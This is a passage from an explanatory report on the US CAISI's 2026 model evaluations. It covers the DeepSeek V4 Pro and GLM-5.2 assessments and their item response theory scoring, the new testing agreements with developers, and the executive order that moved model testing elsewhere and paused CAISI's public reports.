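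The way the change was made probably did more harm than the choice of Fall. CAISI needed to recruit from the AI companies, which could already offer higher pay. Christiano's position showed that having worked at OpenAI did not disqualify someone from working at the center. But an Anthropic researcher thinking of applying in May 2026 would have read that the last person to move from Anthropic to CAISI was removed after four days.

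## May 2026: new testing agreements and the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

On 1 May 2026, while Fall was still new in the job, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China. On 5 May it announced that three more American developers would let it test their models before release.

### How much of the evaluation was Fall's

DeepSeek released V4 on 23 April, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. The Daily Signal reported Fall's selection the same day. CAISI (2026) dates its testing to April, so the staff probably did nearly all of it in about a week. They could work that fast because they already had the benchmarks, the statistical method and a program for testing Chinese models quickly.

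Fall can therefore take very little credit for the evaluation, which doesn't mention him. He may have approved its publication, and as director he was responsible for it. But if the later of his two reported start dates is correct, he began work the day it came out.

### What the center tested

CAISI ran V4 on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were "held-out" tests, whose tasks are not publicly available, so a developer is less likely to have trained a model on them. CAISI staff built one of these, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. The other, ARC-AGI-2, is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Its tasks are "semi-private" because a limited number of outside companies may have seen them.

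The cybersecurity test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. The other tests were established exams in science, mathematics and software repair.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
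| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
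| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The center concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and that V4 trailed the leading American models by about eight months. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

CAISI contrasted this with DeepSeek's own benchmark results, which put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models about two months old at the time. The contrast makes DeepSeek look more boastful than it was, because the company wrote that V4 trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", in a passage that Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted on 24 April. CAISI and DeepSeek agreed that V4 was behind, but their estimates differed by two to five months.

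### Item response theory

The overall scores in the last row of the table are not averages. An average would treat a rise from 50 to 55 percent the same as a rise from 94 to 99 percent, although the second eliminates most of the remaining errors. Comparing averages would also be unfair when a model has no score for one of the tests, as is the case for GPT-5.4 mini.

CAISI instead used an approach inspired by item response theory, a statistical method from psychological testing. Examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is, both at once, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the center's version the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. It works like this:

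1. Record the results in a grid, with a row for each model, a column for each task, and "correct" or "incorrect" in each cell.
2. Assign every model an unknown ability, θ, and every task an unknown difficulty, δ, on the same scale.
3. Assume that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).
4. Find the abilities and difficulties that fit the grid best. The center gave equal weight to each of the five fields, and to each benchmark within a field.
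5. Convert the abilities into points, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players.

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the formula gives the model a 50 percent chance of solving the task, which *Simulating LLM Evaluation Datasets Using Psychometric Models* (Hariri, 2025) compares to a coin flip. The chance rises to 73 percent when the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88 percent when it is two units above.

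The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the gap between their abilities. A given lead therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, so the center can state the lead in points without naming a task.

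On the center's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model. A caption in the DeepSeek evaluation gives a factor of three for 200 points. The two reports almost certainly use the same scale, because a factor of ten over 400 points is a factor of about 3.16 over 200, which rounds to three. The DeepSeek table also calls its scores Elo, and Elo scales usually use a factor of ten for 400 points.

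A 200-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by about 3.2. If the weaker model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, its odds are 1 to 1. The stronger model's odds are then about 3.2 to 1, so it solves 3.2 out of every 4.2 tasks, or about 76 percent. Opus 4.6 led V4 by almost this much, 199 points. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14, so it would solve 93 percent of the tasks in a set where V4 solved half.

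The same 200-point gap produces a smaller difference in the share of tasks solved near the ends of the scale. If the weaker model solves 90 percent of tasks, the stronger one solves about 97 percent, and if the weaker model solves 10 percent, the stronger one solves 26 percent. A difference of a few percentage points on a nearly solved exam can therefore reflect a large difference in ability, though chance also matters more because few tasks separate the models.

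The margins in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals. If the errors are independent, Opus 4.6 led V4 by between 160 and 238 points. V4 led GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, which is within the margin of error, so the center could not clearly establish that China's best model was better than a small, cheap American one.

### What the single number leaves out

The center chose the one-parameter model, the simplest form of the method, because it was easy to use and predicted results well. Hariri explains that this model assumes all questions are equally good at telling strong students from weak ones. But some questions separate students sharply, so that those just below the required level almost always fail, while on others a bit more ability barely improves the chances.

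The method also summarizes each model's ability in a single score, which suits V4 badly. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, and was within five points on two more. It was far behind on the other three, by 14 points in cybersecurity, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Buyers who want help with mathematics or an agent to rewrite software would learn more from these separate results than from the 199-point gap. Eleven days before the evaluation came out, Lambert (2026) had made the general point in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as a single distance hides which abilities it covers.

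The 199-point difference is also hard to reconcile with the published percentages. Even on ARC-AGI-2, where the difference was greatest, Opus 4.6's odds of success were only about twice V4's, but the overall scores imply that they were 3.2 times as high. The mix of tasks may partly explain this, since each benchmark includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that both fail, which reduces the difference between their percentages. Readers cannot check this from the table because the calculation uses results on individual tasks. The center's short description also does not explain how the staff applied the formula, which needs answers that are right or wrong, to PortBench, which gives partial credit.

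### The critics

The best-argued criticism came two weeks later from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models. They traced the large gap to the same three benchmarks and had a complaint about each one:

- on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the center ran V4 on only some of the challenges and estimated the rest;
- PortBench is private to the center, so outsiders can't examine it;
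- on ARC-AGI-2, the center scored results differently from the public leaderboard.

The weighting strengthens their criticism. CTF-Archive-Diamond was V4's only cybersecurity test and ARC-AGI-2 its only test of abstract reasoning, so each made up a whole field, and PortBench made up half of another. If the center's weights apply directly to the nine tests V4 took, these three count for half of the result.

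The three complaints differ in seriousness. Estimating a score from a sample of tasks is a normal use of item response theory, because other models' results show how hard the remaining tasks are. It does add uncertainty, though, and in July the center still published its 32 percent estimate without a margin of error. According to a reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, the official ARC-AGI-2 scores were 85 percent for GPT-5.5 and about 69 percent for Opus 4.6. The center had given these American models lower scores, 79 and 63 percent, but there was no official V4 score to compare. The objection to PortBench is harder to answer, because people outside the center have to trust that its staff built a fair test.

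Brand and Lambert also objected to the basic loop the center used for tasks that need tools, in which the model thinks, runs a command, reads the result and repeats until it finishes or uses up its budget. Developers train their models to work in richer programs such as Claude Code, and Brand and Lambert wanted each model tested in the one that suits it best. They are probably right that the basic loop makes all the scores too low. But it distorts the gap between models only if it lowers some scores more than others, and they gave no evidence that it lowers V4's more.

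The fixed budget may be a bigger problem for V4. Each model got the same number of tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers measure and price a model's work. V4 costs much less per token than the leading American models, so it could have worked longer for the same money.

### Eight months or four?

Other estimates of the gap were mostly smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that also combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Brand and Lambert read the same index as showing a gap of three to seven months since early 2025.

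Comparisons over a longer period come closer to the center's figure. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also used an estimate of about seven months and described V4 as not competitive with the leading American models. ChinaTalk's writers thought V4 felt further behind than DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months.

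Part of the disagreement is about how to convert points into months of delay. Developers release models at intervals, so a trailing model's score usually falls between those of two older leading models. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that measuring from the lower-scoring of the two overstates the delay, while measuring from the higher-scoring one understates it.

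On Epoch's index, for example, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scored slightly lower at 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored higher at about 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight or five months behind, depending on the comparison. Scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through the leading models and measure the distance between the lines. The center drew such lines in its chart, but it also explained its eight-month estimate by comparing V4 with GPT-5, which tends to give a longer delay if V4 was slightly better.

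Some of the remaining difference comes from the private tests, where the evidence favors the center. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models took eight to ten months to match closed models' scores on private benchmarks, but four to six months on public ones. The most natural explanation is that some developers train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which would make V4's results on those tests overstate its general ability. The private gap may be somewhat too large, however, because closed models receive the ARC-AGI-2 tasks through their developers' servers, giving those companies more chance to see them.

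The center took other precautions against an unfair result. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those on which V4 did badly. It ran V4 on rented machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and repeated DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond test to check that the model was working properly. These precautions matter because the center's superiors wanted America to be ahead.

Small gaps on public leaderboards do not refute it either. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) described a Stanford report in which the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart. This difference in scores can't be compared with a delay in months unless we know how fast scores were rising.

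V4 was probably four to eight months behind. Eight months is more believable for unfamiliar problems and cybersecurity, and four for mathematics and science exams. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that Chinese models were losing ground. Brand and Lambert also read the center's chart as showing a widening gap. The center's text is more cautious and describes an American lead that tends to be about eight months.

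### The cost comparison

CAISI also compared the cost of using V4 with that of an American model. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above it.

The result varied because neither company was cheaper for every type of token. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much for new input ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75) but less for output ($3.48 against $4.50). For input that its servers had recently processed, it charged a fifth as much as the other company. This lowers the cost of running agents, which resend the growing record of their work to the model at every step.

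The choice of GPT-5.4 mini is reasonable, because its overall score was close to V4's. But many buyers would want to compare V4 with a stronger, more expensive model such as Opus 4.6, and the center's figures don't help them decide whether the saving is worth the weaker performance. The center also counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison excludes money spent on failed attempts.

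### The agreements of 5 May

Four days after the DeepSeek evaluation, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* includes a statement from Fall, which is the clearest public evidence of his activity in these weeks. "Independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI," he said, adding that the agreements would help the center expand its work at a critical moment.

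Fall is unlikely to have negotiated the agreements from the start, because he had been in the job for less than two weeks and three large companies rarely agree that quickly on terms for handing over unreleased products. No published account describes the negotiations. His statement fits his background, since he presented the testing as a branch of measurement, NIST's traditional business, and did not mention regulation.

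The center already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said these were "ongoing" and that both companies had signed updated versions. The continuing agreement with Anthropic is notable because the president had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its products. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reported that Anthropic was not a named participant in the program, which is true only of the three new agreements.

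Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* overlooked Meta in concluding that every major American frontier developer now took part. Meta was not on the list, and in April it had released a model called Muse Spark, which Epoch AI's index puts about level with Opus 4.6.

### How the testing works

As under the older agreements, the center's staff can examine a model before and after its release. They can also do related research with the developer. According to NIST, developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to help an attacker may still be capable of doing so.

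Developers train models to refuse some requests and add separate filters that check what goes in and out. Testers do not always remove both safeguards. For its July report on GLM-5.2, the center measured the abilities of American models with the filters switched off but the trained refusals still in place. It tested the safeguards themselves on the versions available to the public. The reported abilities may therefore be somewhat below what the models could do with every safeguard removed.

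The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The center's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, but some of the most important tests, such as checking whether a model gives correct advice on nuclear weapons, are hard to run without secret information, so the center depends on other agencies for them.

It works with them through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The Biden administration set this up in November 2024, so *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* was mistaken when it called the group new in May 2026. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

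- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The group had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. Its members develop tests together and try to make models misbehave in fields including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional weapons. They pass the findings on to national security officials, according to NIST's slides from March. This was the part of the center's work closest to what Fall had done before.

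According to the same slides, the center has access to private benchmarks through research agreements with partners outside the government, including the evaluation group METR, the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio.

By 5 May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The number is impressive for so small an office, but it is hard to interpret because the center has not published a list or explained what counts as one evaluation. The total seems to include tests of models already on the market. Nearly all of the evaluations must have taken place before Fall arrived.

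### What the developers did not promise

The texts of the agreements are not public, so outsiders have to rely on the parties' descriptions. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted at the time that the administration had not disclosed details of the agreements or any restrictions it might impose because of a test result.

None of these descriptions mentions a requirement that developers submit every new model, wait for the center's results before a launch, or fix the problems its testers find. In its announcement, NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements" and says developers "frequently" provide models with reduced safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't. The unpublished texts could contain firmer commitments.

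Microsoft's account of its agreement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), emphasizes research. It describes joint work on finding unexpected behavior and ways to misuse a model, with shared data and methods that others can repeat. Microsoft also writes that it and the center will test its frontier models together, but it does not mention giving the center access before release, the main point of the government's announcement. On the same day, Microsoft signed an agreement with the British institute that also covers how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations.

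Even a voluntary arrangement like this can be useful, because developers have their own reasons to learn about a dangerous flaw before their customers do, and the government has more specialists in weapons and espionage than any AI company can hire. But the arrangement is weakest when a company under pressure to launch disagrees with a bad result, which is also when a test would matter most.

### A possible review by the White House

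The White House was also considering stronger measures. On 4 May, the day before the center's announcement, the New York Times reported that President Trump might order government oversight of new models. According to Reuters' *White house considers vetting AI Models before they are released, NYT reports*, the plan involved a working group of technology executives and officials, and the options included a formal government review of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials preferred a system that would give the government first access to a model without the power to block it. White House staff had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

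The second option would have been much like what the center was already doing, but the center was far from certain to get the job. In Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), two unnamed sources described a separate plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. A White House official replied that any announcement would come from the president.

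Commerce was also competing with the intelligence agencies. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in the Washington Post, reported that the administration was sharply divided over giving those agencies a larger role in evaluating models. One unnamed source called it a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides. The new agreements helped Commerce's case by showing that its center already had the companies' cooperation. It is unknown whether anyone timed the announcement for that purpose. President Trump did not sign an order until June.

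The announcement then disappeared from the government's website. On 11 May Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that the link led to an error message and later to the center's general website. Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately answered questions about it. The dispute over who should test models may have been the reason, but there is no direct evidence for this, and the cause could have been as ordinary as an objection to the wording. The Next Web cautioned that removing the page did not necessarily mean the program had ended. The text survives because NIST had also emailed it to subscribers.

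## June and July 2026: the order to stop publishing and the GLM-5.2 report

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which settled part of the dispute over who should test new AI models. It put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of a new testing process and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI still published a 21-page assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 17 July.

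### The testing process in Executive Order 14409

Most of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about cybersecurity. Agencies had to strengthen their own networks. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure could find software flaws and distribute the repairs. Section 3 covers the testing of new models, which Trump assigned to three bodies:

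- the Treasury Department;
- the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks;
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian government networks.

They had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for early access to models.

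The benchmarking process is meant to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. CAISI's evaluations also use benchmarks, but anyone can read the results and try the tasks in the public tests. Under the order, the agencies keep the process secret and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". They must also set a capability threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and the early-access arrangements apply to it.

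Trump left the threshold to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, who has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials from the Pentagon. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because the sentence giving Rudd "such a determination" directly follows the words about sharing assessments. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, took it to mean that Rudd decides when to share them. The more natural reading is that Rudd decides which models count as covered, since the previous sentence uses "determine" for the threshold.

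In June, nobody outside the government could tell which models would qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define the term. The order also left unclear which organizations would do the technical work and how they would pay for it, because the agencies had to use existing funds.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was covered. The developer could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners, which would use the model early to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

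The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public might wait much longer. Anthropic had handled Mythos Preview similarly in April. The text is harder to apply if a developer plans to release a model straight to the public, because there is no earlier release to partners to count the 30 days back from.

The main dispute had been over the length of the window. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump rejected that draft because he thought it would hold back innovation. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, by then outside the White House, helped persuade him to reject it and dropped his objections once the window was shortened.

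Trump's order explicitly barred officials from using it to require a license or approval for a new model. The Brennan Center asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the agencies had finished, or if they and the developer disagreed about a flaw. Formally, the developer could release the model anyway, but it would have reason to hesitate, because Commerce used export controls against two of Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order.

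### The role left for CAISI

The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce "through" the director of NIST, under whom Fall worked. The order also leaves Commerce off the list of those Rudd must consult about which models are covered.

BGR compared the two versions and found that the May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations, so even this small role was added late. The security agencies won control in their contest with Commerce, which got only a consulting role.

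Some officials told the Wall Street Journal, with some justification, that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. The AI Action Plan had given CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and the agreements of 5 May allowed it to test in classified settings. Cybersecurity had also become the most urgent subject since Mythos Preview. Formally, CAISI lost less than this suggests, because Lutnick had told it to lead unclassified evaluations and the new process is classified. The order also deals only with cyber capabilities, so the center's work on biological and chemical weapons could continue.

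The new group was not obviously better prepared either. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all of its senior career officials and proposed to cut its budget by another $700 million. The Treasury knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks. The NSA had the strongest technical staff of the three but had lost its leaders in a political purge the year before.

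The three agencies would probably have needed CAISI's help in practice, because it already had working relationships with the developers, tests that ran quickly and staff who knew how to interpret them. Transformer wrote in July that the center would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, even though the administration had sidelined it. The outcome is hard to check because the White House finalized the framework in August but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

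### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal published its story on Tuesday 9 June, relying on unnamed sources. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials directed CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government put the new order into effect. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity from an office in the White House. CAISI did not report to him.

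Under the order to stop publishing, CAISI was to continue testing and working with other agencies. Two sources later told Transformer that the center had done so.

The instruction is better described as a pause linked to carrying out the order, as originally reported, than as a halt, as in many later accounts. Budd wrote that officials had directed the center to "cease" publishing, and Transformer wrote that the administration had "stopped" it. The pause had no published end date. It might have ended on 1 August, when the testing process and the framework were due. It could also have lasted much longer, because the agencies had to maintain the process as well as develop it, and officials could always say they were still carrying out the order. Nobody has published the instruction, so its exact terms are unknown.

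The stated reason was national security. According to the Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There is a reasonable argument for the order, because criminals can use a government report that ranks models by their ability to break into computers to choose one. If the best choice is an open-weight model that seldom refuses, they can download it immediately.

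The argument is weaker for reports like CAISI's, which gave scores and general descriptions without explaining how to carry out an attack. Developers published similar results, and the British institute had reported in April how far Mythos Preview got in a simulated attack on a company. Stopping CAISI from publishing would have kept little information from a determined attacker, but it would have deprived American businesses of an independent check on developers' claims.

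The new classified process might have given officials a better reason to stop publication. If CAISI's public tests resembled the NSA's secret ones, a reader could estimate the threshold, and a developer could aim just below it. This is only a guess, because no official has publicly given that reason.

Control over policy may also have been a motive. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. An office that publishes its own findings can influence a debate that its superiors would rather manage, and these findings came from a department on the losing side. People can sincerely worry about a leak of sensitive information and also like a rule that gives them control of it.

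Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". In the remarks Gizmodo quotes, she neither confirmed nor explained the instruction. The White House and CAISI did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions. Gizmodo's article does not mention Fall, and his view of the instruction and response to it are unknown.

OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. The company had an interest in this, since an American developer with a signed agreement may well prefer a familiar technical office to the NSA. Its support still makes it harder to claim that the industry wanted the center sidelined.

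While the pause lasted, CAISI's findings could still reach the public through the "system cards" or "model cards" that developers publish with new models, describing each model's abilities and the tests behind its release. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems in confidence, in which case outsiders could not credit it for them.

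### Senator Budd's letter

On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He accepted the administration's concern for security and called the NSA's expertise critical. But he wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and he asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible".

He argued first that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's staff had become a trusted resource for the leading American developers. His second argument was about competition with China. He wrote that the center had shown publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones and had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. Both evaluations he cited were of DeepSeek models, and he gave no example of a published assessment of an American model.

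This was a shrewd way to make the case to a Republican administration. It also left officials an easy compromise, which was to let CAISI publish reports on Chinese models and withhold everything else.

Senator Ted Budd's letter was mild, with no deadline, no questions and no request to see the instruction. The title of his office's 30 June press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), put the request more bluntly. Budd sent copies of the letter to Bessent, Lutnick, Rudd, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, but not to Fall.

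No reply from Cairncross or Kratsios has become public. Kratsios testified to the House on 22 July, but FedScoop's account of the hearing includes nothing about publication. The GLM-5.2 report came out three weeks after the letter. Budd may have helped bring about its release, but the only evidence is the timing.

### The GLM-5.2 assessment

GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, a company that researchers from Tsinghua University founded in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. In January 2026 the company became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. On 16 June, a week after the Journal's story, it released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model.

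Two companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, tested the model before CAISI published anything. On 30 June eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reported that the model did well in their tests at specific tasks in finding vulnerabilities and investigating security incidents. eWeek saw no evidence that it matched Mythos at building attacks.

CAISI's staff reached a similar view using a much wider set of tests. They judged GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as capable in cybersecurity as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This put it about six months behind the American frontier overall and about four months behind in cybersecurity.

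CAISI gave the following scores, in percent. The margins are standard errors, so the true score is usually within about twice the margin in either direction.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | no result | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
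| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
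| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.7 ± 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

The benchmarks measure quite different things:

- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 possible "flags", which range from making the program crash to running any code the attacker likes. The score is the share of flags that the model captures.
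- CTF-Archive-Diamond is the set of capture-the-flag challenges that CAISI had used in May.
- PortBench is CAISI's program-rewriting test, also from May. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes.
- SWE-Bench Verified consists of 489 real problems from 12 public software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, and the score is the share of relevant tests that its corrected code passes.
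- FrontierScience, as CAISI ran it, consists of olympiad-style science problems with short answers, which another model grades.
- GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in biology, chemistry and physics. It keeps only questions that both of two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.
- OTIS-AIME, PUMaC and SMT are sets of 30, 55 and 58 advanced high school mathematics problems.

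The last three benchmarks no longer separate good models from better ones. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai provides for mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. The wording of the prompt therefore affected the scores more than the choice among the five models in the table.

GLM-5.2 was probably better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the evidence is thin outside cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 scored higher on five of the other seven tests given to both models, but all seven differences were smaller than two standard errors. It scored slightly lower on PortBench. Most of the case for ranking it first comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4's 32 percent is an estimate with no margin of error.

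The comparison with Mythos Preview is much clearer. Mythos captured 57.2 percent of the flags on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 captured 21.4 percent. On PortBench, Mythos passed 80.1 percent of the tests and GLM-5.2 passed 41.7 percent. Luck with particular tasks cannot explain gaps of more than 35 points when the margins of error are this small.

ExploitBench flags are not equally serious, so a score needs some interpretation. In July CAISI and the British institute tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which scored 32 percent without once reaching the highest level, the ability to run any code on the target. The most capable American models reached that level on 20 of the 41 flaws, on average (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.2 scored lower than Kimi K3, so it probably reached that level rarely, if ever. A model with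 half of Mythos's flags is much less than half as dangerous if the missing flags include the one for running any code, which lets an attacker take over the machine.

The same joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, compared with the 21.4 percent CAISI had published six days earlier. The difference is small but nearly three times the published margin of error. A change in how staff ran the test could explain it. The margins in the table cover only chance variation, so the full uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

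### Z.ai's own claims

Z.ai had written that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests, and that its coding ability was roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption". CAISI's staff agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but they did not accept the comparison with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6.

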